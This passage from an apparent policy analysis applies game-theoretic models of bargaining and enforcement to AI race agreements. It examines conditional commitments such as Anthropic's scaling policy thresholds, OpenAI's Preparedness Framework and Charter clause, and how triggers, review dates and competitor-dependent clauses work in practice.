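A side that holds out forgoes the 4 a year it could already be getting. If its rival gives in, the side gains an extra 2 a year for good, which is worth 2/r today at a discount rate of r. The side is indifferent between giving in and holding out when its rival's yearly chance of giving in is 2r. Since either side may give in at this rate, the standoff lasts 1/(4r) years on average.

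Once a deal is in place, suppose that a cheat gets 10 a year until the other side finds out, and nothing afterwards. If discovery takes a year, the less favoured side will keep its promise only when r is below 51%. As in the earlier repeated games, a chance that the race will soon end works like a higher discount rate, so the table adds the two together:

| Discount rate plus yearly chance that the race ends | Average standoff | Would the deal hold? |
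|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 years | Yes |
| 10% | 2.5 years | Yes |
| 25% | 1 year | Yes |
| 50% | 6 months | Barely |
| 75% | None, as there is nothing to bargain for | No |

When the future may be short, the effect on enforcement matters more than the effect on bargaining. A shorter future gradually reduces the standoff over terms, but below a certain length no promise is believable and the terms no longer matter. Faster detection of cheating lowers that point considerably. If each side could discover cheating within three months, the deal would hold even if the race had only about six months left on average, and the sides would also settle quickly.

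AI could make an agreement both hard to reach and hard to enforce. If the terms decide who is ahead when superintelligence arrives, their consequences may be permanent, so governments have reason to bargain as hard as they would over a border. But they may have only a year or two left in which to punish cheating, so they also have reason to doubt each other's promises. They would not have the nine years it took to negotiate START.

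The commitment problem described earlier gives a party that expects to grow weaker another reason to refuse. In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley studied how patience affects this problem. Suppose a deal gives a country 5 this year but only 2 a year after that, because its rival will be strong enough to cut its share. Racing gives it 3 every year. The country should accept the deal only if it values each year less than two-thirds as much as the year before. A patient government would therefore race, which is the opposite of the prediction from the simpler repeated games.

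### Promises with a trigger

A conditional commitment lets rivals agree early but delay the burden of acting. They promise now to do something if a stated event occurs, before either knows who will be ahead at that point.

Even a party that sees little danger can accept such a promise. In the earlier example, country A thought there was a 50% chance that AI was dangerous, and country B thought it was 2%. B refused to pause, but would have accepted after two failed safety tests. It could therefore promise before the tests to pause if a model fails both. Suppose that a dangerous model fails each test half the time and a harmless one a tenth of the time. B then estimates that it has a 1.5% chance of having to pause, and that the promise is slightly better than no agreement. To A, the promise is worth about 5, compared with 15 for an immediate pause, because a dangerous model would fail both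 tests only a quarter of the time.

AI companies have made promises of this kind since 2023, when Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if its models were about to reach a new level of capability before adequate protections were ready. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar frameworks.

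Anthropic gave up that promise in February 2026. On 2 December, the newest version of the policy that Anthropic (2026) listed was 3.4, in force since 8 July. It separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) says of the stricter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

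### Who decides that a threshold has been crossed?

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is the best test so far of how a trigger works in practice. The company considers it met if AI could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or if automated research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling in pace described earlier. By Anthropic's definition, if models normally improve ninefold in a year on some combined measure, doubling the pace means they improve roughly eighty-one-fold in a year.

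Anthropic makes this judgement itself, and outsiders have found it hard to check. Its August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that METR, which saw the unredacted version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the same report. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it "plausible" that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't. Current measurements are far too imprecise for a rule that depends on the difference between 1.97 and 2.

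On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had seen in current ones. Its policy allows this for a good reason, since the figures show an acceleration only after the research behind it has happened. Anthropic admitted in an earlier filing that it had noticed a past acceleration only afterwards. But judging the threshold by expectations requires a forecast, and Zinner notes that Anthropic hasn't published enough of its forecasts for readers to assess them.

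A company that sets its own threshold can also change it. Anthropic revised this one in April and again in July, and admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Its board approves such changes after consulting a trust that the company set up to protect its mission. Despite the revisions, Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later. Meeting it commits the company to keep full logs of its AI development, carry out ambitious security projects, test its models' alignment systematically and publish the results, but doesn't commit it to slow down.

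### Review dates and expiry dates

A trigger can also be a date. Nobody has to judge whether a date has arrived, and the parties have to forecast only how long their terms will remain suitable. Collingridge favoured decisions that people could easily correct, and a scheduled review gives the parties a chance to correct theirs. An expiry date also makes bargaining easier because less is at stake. In the example based on Fearon's model, at a discount rate of 5%, the difference between the two deals is worth 40 if they last forever but less than 6 if they last three years.

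However, a known end date brings back the last-round problem, in which nobody can punish a breach that comes just before the agreement ends. The Non-Proliferation Treaty partly avoided this because its members could extend it beyond its initial 25-year term, and in 1995 they made it permanent.

Parties can also miss a scheduled review. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks, calls for a review at least once a year. Not For Private Gain (2026), a group that campaigned against OpenAI's corporate restructuring, found in September that the company hadn't updated the document since April 2025. OpenAI had intended to add safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities before it built one, but it still hadn't written that part when it judged that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI slowed some of its training and promised an update, but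 the group says the company was improvising its safeguards by then.

### Stepping aside for a rival

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI commits to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that comes close to building AGI first. The Charter's example of a typical trigger is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

Armstrong's model shows why a follower might keep such a promise. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 0.5, so that a rival's success is worth half as much to a company as its own. While both compete, the leader can maintain a safety level of only 0.6, and the follower expects a payoff of 0.3. If the follower steps aside, the leader can be completely safe, and the follower's expected payoff rises to 0.5. With an enmity of 1, the follower expects nothing either way and has no reason to help.

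The Charter doesn't name a judge, and leaves the details to case-by-case agreements. OpenAI would have to decide for itself that a competitor was both close to AGI and trustworthy. To judge how close a rival was, it would have to forecast two years of secret work, when experts disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. Judging trustworthiness is even harder for a company whose founders and staff believe they are more careful than their rivals. The clause also doesn't cover what to do if two rivals qualify at once, which could happen when several developers are within months of each other.

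It is unclear whether OpenAI still means to keep the promise. The clause remained in the published Charter in mid-2026, and Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require the company to adopt the Charter. But Euronews (2026) found no mention of stepping aside in the new principles OpenAI published in April, which describe the company as "a much larger force in the world". In September the campaigners asked OpenAI to confirm the commitment and explain how it would work.

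### Clauses that relax a promise

Other conditions release a company from a promise when its rivals don't show restraint. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to lower its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, and must announce the adjustment publicly.

Anthropic has gone further and made its main promises to delay depend on its competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which roughly means models that meet the threshold for automated research:

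| | Every close rival can show that its AI is safe | Some close rival can't |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic clearly ahead | No close rivals, so it delays until it has a strong safety case or loses its lead | The same |
| Rivals level or close behind | It delays until it is at least as safe as they are | No promise to delay |

The bottom right-hand cell describes a race, which was probably the actual situation in December 2026. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the promises don't cover. Amodei wrote in November that the company would stop if it ever came to believe nobody could build AI safely. But that promise has no stated threshold, and Anthropic alone would judge whether its beliefs had changed.

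Anthropic dropped its promise to pause dangerous AI development because, it argues, a careful developer that stopped alone would let the most careless ones set the pace and would lose its chance to do safety research on advanced models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* reports that Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Critics thought the original promise had no exception for what competitors did. In a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader quoted an earlier description of these promises, which said that companies would delay "if needed", and argued that it would be odd if that had meant only when others delayed too.

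Conditional restraint suits an assurance game, but if every company waits for strong evidence that its rivals are safe, no company has to go first. The clauses are also vulnerable to mistakes. Suppose four companies each check on their rivals every three months, and each check has a 5% chance of wrongly showing that a rival has broken its promise. Over two years, the chance of at least one false alarm is 81%. If one company relaxing its restraint then justifies the next doing the same, a single mistake could lead all four to abandon their promises.

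An outside judge could reduce these errors, and would have less reason than a competitor to see a violation. The judge would still need a trigger it could measure. The computing power used in a training run is easy to check, but it becomes a poorer guide to danger every year as algorithms improve. How much AI is speeding up its own development is much closer to what the parties fear, but METR couldn't determine whether Anthropic had crossed a threshold of this kind, even after seeing the company's private data.
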